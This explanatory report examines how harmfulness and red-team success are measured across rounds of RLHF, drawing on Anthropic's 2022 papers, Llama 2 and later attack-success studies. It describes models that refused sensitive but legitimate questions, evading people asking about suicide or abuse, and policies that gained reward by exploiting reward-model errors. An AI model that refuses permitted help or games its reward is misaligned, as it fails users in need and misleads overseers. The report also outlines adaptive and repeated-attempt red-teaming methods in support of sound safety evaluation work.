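# Harmfulness and red-team success across successive rounds of RLHF

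## What a round of RLHF is and how harmfulness is measured between rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and asks people which of two answers they prefer. The developer then trains a second model to predict those choices, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. RLHF became the standard way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant. Developers use it to make assistants more helpful and less harmful, where harm includes assisting with a crime, producing abuse, or giving unqualified medical advice.

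Large developers usually run several rounds of RLHF. Interconnects' *frontier model post training* counts six rounds of preference data for Meta's Llama 3.1, five for its predecessor Llama 2, and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. Each round produces a new version of the model, and one would expect later versions to give fewer harmful answers and to better resist attempts to provoke them. Developers have published a fair amount of evidence on this, but the units they use mostly can't be converted into one another.

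### From two answers to a new version

A round begins when a person sends the current model a message, gets two answers back and picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers did this at every turn of a conversation. Those who wanted help picked the more helpful answer. Others were red-teaming, meaning that they deliberately tried to make the model give harmful answers. They picked the more harmful answer, which let them keep pushing the model further in that direction, and training then treated the answer they rejected as the better one. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method at Meta, where annotators wrote a prompt that they thought would bring out unsafe behaviour and then chose the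 safest answer.

The recorded choices train a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers get their meaning from a formula that turns a difference in score into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. This process penalizes confident wrong predictions the most. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score wouldn't change the probabilities, and a score of 2.5 has no meaning on its own.

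Next the developer trains the chat model, or policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the policy answer a batch of prompts, scores the answers, and shifts the policy slightly towards those that scored well. Another, rejection sampling, draws several answers to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest score. PPO runs usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the starting model. Bai and colleagues set this penalty so low that they suspected it was unnecessary.

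The developer then asks people to choose between the new version's answers and adds their choices to the earlier ones. It fits a new reward model to the enlarged set and trains another policy against that model. Anthropic did this roughly once a week in 2022.

### Why the latest version has to supply the data

If a developer collects one large set of human choices and keeps training against it, the measured reward goes up while quality as a human would judge it stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain the cause in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model has learned only from answers written by the model that existed when people made their choices. Training moves the policy away from those answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it learned from,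 and its scores become less accurate.

Bai and colleagues found that a policy can overfit to its reward model. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. Both reward models scored the policy similarly up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores. Touvron and colleagues warn that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's answers, so Meta collected new preference data on the latest model before each round of tuning.

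Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF, using a large reward model in place of human labellers to supply the "true" score. After one round, a policy that moved far enough from its starting point ended with a true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at that distance, though most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. The models were very small, and the score measured general quality, with no separate measure of harm. The result therefore supports the idea that repeated rounds limit overoptimisation, but it is weak evidence about how fast harmfulness should fall in a commercial chatbot.

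Teams also work in rounds for practical reasons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that labelling companies deliver data in weekly batches. It also notes that the need for data from the current model is not well documented in public. Interconnects adds that small training runs let a team check that it is on track. The number of rounds therefore partly reflects a delivery schedule, and a model trained in six rounds has not necessarily had more safety work than one trained in four.

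### Steps, versions and amounts of data

A chart of harmfulness under RLHF can have any of three quantities on its x-axis. Touvron and colleagues' Llama 2 paper uses all three, which makes it convenient for comparing them.

The finest scale for plotting harmfulness is training steps within a single run. Llama 2's PPO runs lasted between 200 and 400 steps. Each point on such a curve is a checkpoint, a saved state of the model partway through the run. The reward model stays the same throughout and no new human judgements are added, so the curve shows the effect of optimizing the policy further against that reward model.

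Versions are much coarser. Meta's ran from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and each new version changed the preference data, the reward model and sometimes the recipe. Meta used only rejection sampling up to V4, then added PPO on top. If V5 were safer than V4, either the extra data or the extra algorithm might be the reason.

Models can also be compared by the amount of safety data they were trained on. Meta trained six variants with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, and held the helpfulness data constant at around 900,000 examples. These variants are not successive rounds, since nobody attacked the 10% model to find material for the 25% model. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding safety data, but not the effect of the back-and-forth between attackers and developers.

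Successive RLHF versions are often separately trained models, so joining them with a line on a graph can also wrongly suggest that one model gradually improved. Bai and colleagues write that "we retrain a new model per iteration", and Touvron and colleagues mention that each new RLHF version started again from the base model. Each version passes mostly data to the next, so a later version can lose behaviors that an earlier one had. Meta trained V3 only on answers sampled from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhymes. Meta then brought back the best answers from all previous rounds for training. A model could presumably lose a habit of refusing some kind of request in the same way.

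Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the original supervised model, from the previous policy, and from a blend of old and new weights. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust. Policies that started from the previous policy inherited its overoptimization and mostly failed to recover from it.

### What each measure counts

The violation rate is the share of answers to a set of test prompts that raters judge to break a safety policy. For Llama 2, Meta used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts and a five-point scale on which 1 and 2 meant a violation, and took the majority view of three raters. A 3 meant a safe answer that was unhelpful or had some other major fault, so a model could have a low violation rate without being useful, and one that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Falcon, a rival model, had a violation rate similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter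 Llama 2 chat model, largely because its answers were only one or two sentences long, but its mean rating was lower, at 3.88 against 4.45.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks judged to have produced a harmful answer. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack, how many tries it includes, or who judges. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of how much the judge alone can change the measured rate. Exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. This is as much a concern for successive versions of a model as for rival products, because training changes how a model phrases its refusals, and a judge may misread one phrasing more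 often than another.

Meta's red-teamers measured γ, the average number of prompts triggering a violation that one tester finds in an hour. Meta calls γ the model's robustness, which is confusing because a lower γ means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

Reward-model scores are the easiest measure to collect, because they need no new human work. A developer runs each version on the same prompts and averages the scores. These averages may overstate progress, because the policy was trained to maximize a score of this kind. Meta used its own reward models to choose between candidates within each round, and checked the major versions with human raters. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's own reward models.

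Elo scores, which come from chess, summarize head-to-head choices between models. A model with a lead of d Elo points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. This is the reward-model formula with a different base and scale, and setting the two equal gives 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. So if version B's answers score one unit above version A's, people should prefer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and B's Elo score should be about 174 points higher. But Bai and colleagues found that the Elo scores from their crowdworkers did not match the preference model's predictions as training went on. Even a correct harmlessness Elo shows only which model people find less harmful when they see both, not how often either one gives harmful answers. A model with a large lead could still give a harmful answer one time in ten, or one time in ten thousand.

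### Old attacks and new ones

Any of these measures can come from a fixed test, which uses the same prompts for every version of the model, or from an adaptive test, in which attackers adjust their prompts to the version they are attacking. The two kinds of test can give completely different results.

In a hypothetical example, testers write 200 attacks on version 1, and 40 succeed, a rate of 20%. The developer adds those 40 to the training data, produces version 2, and tries them again. Version 2 refuses 36 of them, or 90%. The testers then write 200 new attacks on version 2, and 40 succeed again. The fixed test shows a large improvement and the adaptive test shows none. Both results are correct, because version 2 has learned to handle most of those 40 prompts and perhaps their close variants, but testers can still find other attacks as easily as before.

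Some of the 90% may not reflect learning, because the forty attacks were selected for having each worked once. If a typical attack works only half the time, an unchanged version 1 would refuse about twenty of them on the replay.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of twelve defences. Originally, reported attack success was near zero for most of them, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adaptive tests are therefore the better guide to what a determined person could do. However, the attackers change along with the model, whereas a fixed test keeps the same questions. Bai and colleagues note that their pool of crowdworkers shifted during the project and probably improved, and that people who had done the task many times may have moved towards more esoteric conversations.

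### When attackers work harder

Ehghaghi and colleagues use an example to show that attack success rate doesn't measure how many attempts an attack takes. A user asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

A version tested with one try per prompt will look far safer than an identical version tested with fifty. If a prompt has a chance p of working on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one method took the best of 392 sampled answers while its rival got a single answer per prompt. At p = 1%, at least one of 392 tries succeeds about 98% of the time. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model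 undisguised requests fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, though they note that some of the requests were not very harmful.

One remedy is to put the effort into the score. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose to mark down each success according to how many calls to the target model it took:

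score = max(0, S − c(K/N)²)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls after the first, N is the maximum allowed value of K, and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2. With N = 100, a success on the first call scores 1, one that needs 50 further calls scores 0.95, and one that needs all 100 scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate, which they want reported alongside the ordinary success rate. They count calls to the target because each call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

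The idea is sound, but the numbers so far are less informative than they look. Menon and Cheng tried three attack methods on three small models with a single automated judge. In one of the methods, PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The penalty reduced PAIR's rate on the model Zephyr from 60% to 48%, a cut of exactly one fifth, and the other two models show the same cut. This happened because PAIR used its full allowance of 20 rounds every time, so every success received the maximum penalty, whether it came early or late. The penalty also depends on the limit, N. A success on the twentieth call loses the full 0.2 when the limit is 20, but only about 0.001 when it is 250. Two versions of a model are therefore comparable on this score only if the attackers had the same limit for both. The score also leaves out the attacker's own time, which is most of what human red-teaming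 requires and which γ does include.

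## Anthropic's weekly retrained models, 2022

Wolf and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2022 project with the first use of iterated RLHF. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week for roughly five weeks, but during that time they collected comparisons about helpfulness and none from red-teaming, so their results can't show whether harmfulness fell from week to week. Their paper is more useful for understanding how a model can learn to refuse too much and how far to trust a reward score late in training.

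### Who attacked the models

The main models had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each RLHF run began from a context-distilled model. To make one, Anthropic gave a plain language model some sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, recorded its predictions of the next word, and trained it to make the same predictions without the samples. The resulting model behaved like an assistant but had not been trained on human choices between answers. At the start of the project, crowdworkers could talk only to this model.

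Anthropic hired the crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. A core group of about 30 worked on the project regularly, and a second group worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. For example, they might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to provoke the model into using toxic language.

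Bai and colleagues vetted workers by how well they wrote and didn't filter them by the quality of their choices. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same answer about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Even so, single choices in this data are noisy, and the reward model has to average over many of them.

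### Three batches of comparisons

The data fall into three batches, according to which model wrote the answers.

| Batch | Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Context-distilled model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
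| Online | A succession of RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

Bai and colleagues call the first two batches combined the static dataset. The base batch contains 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, which make up 95% of all the red-teaming data and come from attacks on a model that had not yet been trained with RLHF. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so these came from roughly 10,000 conversations.

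The online batch, the part of the data collected over repeated rounds, contains no red-teaming. Anthropic therefore never trained a weekly model on failures that attackers had found in an earlier weekly model, so the project can't show how harmfulness changes as red-teaming data accumulate over rounds.

Harmlessness could still have changed during those weeks for other reasons. By the counts in the table, adding the online batch lowered the share of red-teaming comparisons from 31% to 27%. This could matter because helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all red-teaming, and the models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on helpfulness therefore tends to give the higher score to the answer that red-teamers picked as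 more harmful.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected large models less than small ones. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. A shift from 31% to 27% probably had little effect on the largest models.

### What the weekly rounds improved

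Crowdworkers compared checkpoints of the final online models with one another. The resulting chart shows Elo scores for helpfulness over a single RLHF run, relative to the context-distilled model at the start of the run. Scores rose considerably, both for a model trained to be helpful and harmless and for one trained only to be helpful. The chart doesn't show how the models changed from week to week or how harmful the checkpoints were.

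A second experiment tested whether the newer data were better than the same number of older comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the base batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches, keeping the total and all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful for training, at least for helpfulness.

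The experiment is weaker evidence for the weekly rounds themselves. A third of the second policy's data came from rejection sampling, which needed no retrained policy, and the experiment can't separate that contribution from the online one. The batches also differed in who labelled them and how. Bai and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers improved during the project, which would favour the later batches. During the online phase, workers hired through Upwork could also rewrite one of the model's answers, and Anthropic stored the rewrite as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data, but those comparisons include answers that a person had improved, which the base batch lacks.

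Fresh data could still plausibly help, because better answers are harder to tell apart, and a reward model trained only on mediocre ones has little basis for comparing them. The final reward model agreed with people's choices on 74% of test comparisons from the base batch, 70% from the rejection-sampling batch and 67% from the online batch. The same could be true of harmlessness, but neither experiment tested it.

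Anthropic also had to keep the weekly data varied. RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, so a single policy would have given workers many similar answers. Bai and colleagues addressed this in part by deploying checkpoints from several weeks at the same time. The online batch therefore mixes model versions and doesn't divide neatly into five weekly sets.

### Harmlessness with and without red-teaming data

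The paper's main chart includes harmlessness Elo scores for models of different sizes, relative to the 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their answers at every turn, writing new messages as they went, so the test was adaptive. It gave only relative scores. In a separate study that year, Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded.

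Bai and colleagues' clearest result is that models trained only to be helpful were "far easier to red-team" than models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), likewise describes the model trained on both as significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one. This contrast between using about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons and using none shows that the data helped, but not how much each additional batch contributed.

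The comparison between static and online models is much harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues write that crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models, but they give no separate figure for harmlessness. They also list several differences between the two sets of models besides the weekly data. The online model had about 20% more data. Its PPO run trained on each batch of sampled answers four times, while the static runs did so once. Its reward model could process 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a conversation, up from 1,024. The workforce also changed over the project.

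Anthropic ran the equal-sized experiment to address the first three of these concerns, but it tested only helpfulness, so all of them remain unresolved for harmlessness. If the online model was less harmful than the static one, the cause could be the longer PPO training or the better reward model, but it certainly wasn't new red-teaming data.

Another measurement suggests that the final online run did little to improve harmlessness. At intervals during training, Bai and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already judged and checked whether the policy gave a higher probability to the better one. Its accuracy on harmlessness pairs didn't seem to improve. They suspect this was because the run used a much larger share of helpfulness prompts. The measurement is indirect, since a policy could refuse harmful requests well and still be poor at ranking other models' answers.

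All of these results also concern average behaviour, which Bai and colleagues say was their focus. They did not address bad behaviour in the worst case. An Elo score averages over many attacks by many workers, so a model's score could improve even if the model still had some rare and serious failure.

### How the policy learned to refuse

Anthropic used so many helpfulness prompts because, earlier in the project, many of its RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the model would recommend therapy if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness.

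Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's scores for answers in the comparison data, separately for helpfulness and red-teaming, and then tracked the policy's average score on each kind of prompt during training. The policy's answers to helpfulness prompts scored within the usual range of the data, but its answers to red-teaming prompts reached the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. The researchers expected a model with this pattern to be "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful".

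Part of the explanation is that refusing is easy to learn. Once a policy recognizes that a request is harmful, it can give the same stock refusal every time, whereas being helpful requires a different answer for each request.

The labels made this worse. Suppose a worker asks for help with a robbery and gets one detailed plan and one vague one. The worker picks the detailed plan as more harmful, and training treats the vague plan as the better answer. The conversation then continues from the detailed plan, so the next two answers are likely to be bad too. From many such pairs, a reward model can learn that vague plans are better than detailed ones, and that a refusal is better than both, without any example of a really good reply.

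Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained no examples of this behavior beyond the first turn of a conversation.

More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Bai and colleagues point out that if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful answer, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. So even if the weekly rounds had included red-teaming, with workers still choosing the worse answer, the harmlessness score might soon have stopped rising. The extra comparisons could also have made the model refuse more legitimate requests.

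Anthropic responded by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during RLHF, which Bai and colleagues say partly resolved the problem. They also recommended having red-teamers choose the best answer, as Meta later did for Llama 2. They had tried something similar early on, but some workers found it confusing to provoke a model into harmful behaviour while rewarding it for resisting, and they often made mistakes.

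The final online model still sometimes evaded sensitive questions, as earlier models had. Bai and colleagues sampled 17 answers to each question in a published set and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. When someone asked what to do if they didn't want to live anymore, the model replied that it didn't understand the question. It gave much the same reply to someone whose aunt tied them to a radiator, but it gave sensible and sympathetic advice to a person who feared they had HIV. The first two replies fail people who may be in danger, but a red-teamer looking for toxic text or criminal advice would have nothing to report.

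Bai and colleagues found that by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, they could produce a model that avoided sensitive topics or one that almost always engaged with them. A later version may therefore be more or less harmful than an earlier one because the developer changed this balance, regardless of what red-teamers found in between. The labelling problem also spread beyond Anthropic's own models. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers have used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset to train more than 200 models.

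### What a second reward model can detect

Bai and colleagues checked reward scores without collecting new human judgments by splitting the static dataset in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models, and the two models' scores for that policy diverged after about 150,000 training samples.

A little algebra shows why the gap is informative. Suppose that q is the quality people would see in an answer, and that each reward model adds an error of its own:

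score from the reward model used in training = q + e₁

score from the other reward model = q + e₂

Training raises the first reward model's score, q + e₁. The increase can come from better answers, which raise q, or from answers that this reward model overrates, which raise e₁. If the two errors are unrelated, e₂ stays near its usual average, and the gap between the two scores shows roughly how much of the gain comes from e₁. Once the scores separate, some of the gain is coming from mistakes in the reward model used for training. Further increases in its score are then poor evidence that people would find the policy better or safer.

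Bai and colleagues found that, early in training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Their explanation is that a small change of size δ in the policy should increase the reward in proportion to δ and the KL divergence in proportion to δ². Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence, and each improvement moves the policy further from the answers the reward model was trained on.

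The figure of 150,000 samples applies only to that experiment, so a developer with another setup would have to run the test again. Bai and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens in these runs, compared with 128 in their other runs, and found that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The test can also miss failures that the two reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, because e₂ then rises along with e₁ and no gap appears. Excessive refusal is probably one such failure. Both halves of the data came from the same workers, under the same instruction to pick the more harmful answer. Both reward models therefore presumably learned to prefer a flat refusal, and a policy that refused every sensitive question would have scored well with both.

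Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. Overfitting means doing well on the training data but worse on new data for the same task, whereas overoptimization can happen even while the measured score rises on new data. The split-data test is well suited to catching overfitting, but catching overoptimization requires human judgements or a stand-in for them that doesn't share the reward model's flaws.

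Crowdworkers' comparisons gave Bai and colleagues' final online models much lower Elo scores for helpfulness than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the test conversations differed from those used in training. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworker tests, the models being tested had also written all the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its scores were much closer to those from the crowdworkers.

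Some of the rest may come from adding up score differences. If a reward model scores checkpoint A two points above B, and B two points above C, each gap predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring checkpoint 88% of the time. Together the gaps put A four points above C, which predicts that people will choose A over C 98% of the time. People may choose A less often than that, in which case adding up many modest improvements exaggerates the total. A developer who adds up reward gains over many weekly versions could make the same error.

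According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), true quality improves at first, then often declines. Lambert adds that in the best-known simulation of this, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the decline came later and was gentler with a larger learned reward model, which agrees with Anthropic's finding on size.

Weekly retraining is only a partial defence against overoptimization. Anthropic pooled its data and restarted each policy from the same initial model. This combination did best in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, but still left some overoptimization after four rounds.

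## Anthropic's crowdworker attacks on four types of model, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) measured how often attackers could get a harmful answer from Anthropic's models. The weekly project used the same family of models but didn't measure this. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on twelve models, which came in four types and three sizes. Each attack was a live conversation, so attackers could adapt to the model's replies. The main charts plot results against model size, with a separate line for each type.

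The study compares different safety interventions applied to the same base models. The four types range from a model with no safety work to one trained with RLHF, but they are not successive versions from a series of rounds.

### Four ways of building an assistant

The plain model's prompt contained one example conversation, which was enough to make it reply as an assistant. The prompted model either had fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its prompt or was trained through context distillation to behave as if it did. The rejection-sampling model generated 16 answers from the prompted model, ranked them with a reward model, and showed the attacker the two highest-scoring ones. The RLHF model started as the prompted model and was then trained to score higher on the same reward model.

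Anthropic trained the reward model on the choices workers made while attacking the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. Training required many such choices, so 46% of all attacks targeted that prompted model.

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

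The study therefore covers only one round of red-teaming and training, in which workers attacked the prompted model, Anthropic trained a reward model on the results, and workers attacked the models built with it. Ganguli and colleagues don't report a second round, in which Anthropic would have trained on the attacks that succeeded against the RLHF model and then tested the new version. So the study can't show whether further rounds would have helped as much as the first.

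*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a September 2022 Anthropic policy memo with the same title as the paper, groups the four types by whether they used red-team data and concludes that such data can "harden" models against attack. The study alone can't establish this, because it had no rejection-sampling or RLHF model built without red-team data. The improvement might have come from using any reward model at all. However, the helpfulness-only models that Bai and colleagues trained provide the missing comparison, so the memo's conclusion is probably right.

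### What the attackers reported

Workers wrote a short description of their plan and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. As in the weekly project, they continued from the more harmful of two answers. This made the test somewhat harsher than ordinary use, because workers had two chances per turn to get a harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, at least one of two answers will be harmful 19% of the time.

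At the end, workers rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). They didn't know which model they had been attacking, so they couldn't put less effort into attacking one they believed to be safe. Anthropic later used these ratings to train a model that scores harmfulness on an absolute scale.

Most ratings were near one end of the scale or the other, and workers reported success about 35% of the time. This average covers all twelve models and gives the most weight to the large prompted model, so it isn't the success rate against RLHF. It also depends on which ratings count as successes. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, analysed the same attacks and counted 8,934 successes, or 23%, apparently because they included only ratings of 4.

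Ganguli and colleagues charted the average ratings for each model but published no table of success rates. They conclude from the chart that rejection sampling made models particularly hard to attack, that the prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, and that there was no clear trend with size.

The failure of prompting surprised Ganguli and colleagues, since their earlier work had found that the same prompt made models less toxic, especially at 52 billion parameters. That work tested models on a fixed, published set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They suggest that those prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. If so, prompting is an example of an intervention that looks effective on a fixed test but does little on an adaptive one.

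A simplified calculation shows why rejection sampling did so well. Suppose that each answer from the prompted model is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and that the reward model always ranks harmless answers above harmful ones. Someone attacking the prompted model sees two answers, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)². Someone attacking the rejection-sampling model sees a harmful answer only if no more than one of the 16 is harmless, which has probability

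p¹⁶ + 16p¹⁵(1 − p)

If the underlying model responds harmfully to a request half the time, rejection sampling cuts the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful response per turn from 75% to about 0.03%. If the model responds harmfully 90% of the time, the chance falls only from 99% to 51%. Rejection sampling therefore helps much less with requests that the model nearly always gets wrong. These figures assume a perfect reward model. The real one made mistakes, so the real benefit must have been smaller.

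Ganguli and colleagues write that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive, but this was an impression from reading the answers, which they didn't measure. They also didn't measure how useful the models were in these conversations, so the ratings don't distinguish a vague non-answer from a thoughtful refusal.

### What the reward model scored

For the second measure of success, Anthropic used a reward model instead of human judgement at the time of testing. The model scored each of the assistant's replies in the context of the conversation up to that point, and Anthropic recorded the lowest score. A conversation with one harmful reply and three refusals therefore counts as harmful. Using the mean score instead made little difference to the results.

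Ganguli and colleagues call the result a harmlessness score, but they trained the reward model to predict both helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores mean less harmful replies.

On this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling. The other three types showed little change with size. Prompting again made little difference, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model scored slightly better than the prompted one. The abstract's main finding, that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", comes from this measure alone, since the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

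Some conversations with the rejection sampling and RLHF models still went badly, with scores far below the average, so both score distributions have a long lower tail. In one, the RLHF model kept helping with a harmful request, using information it had made up, before it refused.

### The same model set the reward and marked the test

Anthropic trained the RLHF models to get high scores from the reward model, then used the reward model's scores to judge how harmless the models were. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected these models to do well "by design", because RLHF explicitly maximizes harmlessness.

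Bai and colleagues' split-data test can detect this problem. Ganguli and colleagues tested with apparently the same kind of score, and had no second reward model to check how much of the gain came from the first one's errors.

Rejection sampling has the same problem, because picking the highest-scoring answers favours those that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the simulation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, found a similar relationship between measured and true scores for rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Comparisons with the plain and prompted models are therefore biased in favour of the two types that used the reward model.

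It is less clear that this could explain the trend with size. Anthropic paired each chat model with a reward model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model was larger than the others and was also trained with a better reward model. Ganguli and colleagues don't state the size of the reward model that did the scoring. If they used the largest one throughout, the scores would favour the largest RLHF model, because only that model was trained against it. If they matched the sizes, the scores came from three different reward models and may not be comparable.

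When Bai and colleagues trained small policies against small reward models, the largest reward model eventually gave the policies poor scores. Scores that rise with model size could therefore reflect better reward models as much as any advantage of larger policies.

The rejection sampling results are some evidence against dismissing the trend. Rejection sampling used the same pairing of sizes and its scores stayed flat, so better reward models didn't automatically produce a rise. This isn't decisive, because RLHF can optimize much harder against a reward model than choosing among 16 answers can.

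The reward model's scores also agree to some extent with human judgement. Attacks that workers rated as more successful generally had lower harmlessness scores, although the scores varied a lot at every rating. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of conversations with other chatbots, and the replies that people had marked as harmful scored significantly lower. The scores therefore carry information about harm in replies from models that weren't trained against them, but this result doesn't establish that they remain accurate for an RLHF model that was.

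The safest interpretation is that larger RLHF models scored better on Anthropic's reward model when attacked. It is uncertain whether people would have found the largest of these models harder to attack than the smallest.

### How far people agreed on success

The human ratings avoid this overlap, but they have problems of their own. Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and asked three other workers to rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

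κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure. On the same two categories, kappa among the reviewers alone was 0.55.

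If two raters each called 35% of attacks successful, they would agree by chance on about 55% of attacks (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 77%.

Over thousands of attacks, disagreement of this sort mostly makes differences between models look smaller. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for an imperfect judge. If α is the true success rate, and the judge correctly recognizes a share t of successes but wrongly counts a share f of failures, the expected measured rate is

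tα + f(1 − α)

If t is 80% and f is 20%, a real fall from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 44% to 32%. So noisy ratings could have hidden a modest improvement with size, but probably not a large one.

That assumes raters make the same mistakes on every model, which may not be true. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their workers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon or an illegal drug would work. A larger model may write more convincing nonsense, and a worker who can't check it may report a success. This would raise f for larger models and could cancel out a real improvement. The published kappas combine the prompted and RLHF models, so they can't show whether raters had more trouble with one than the other.

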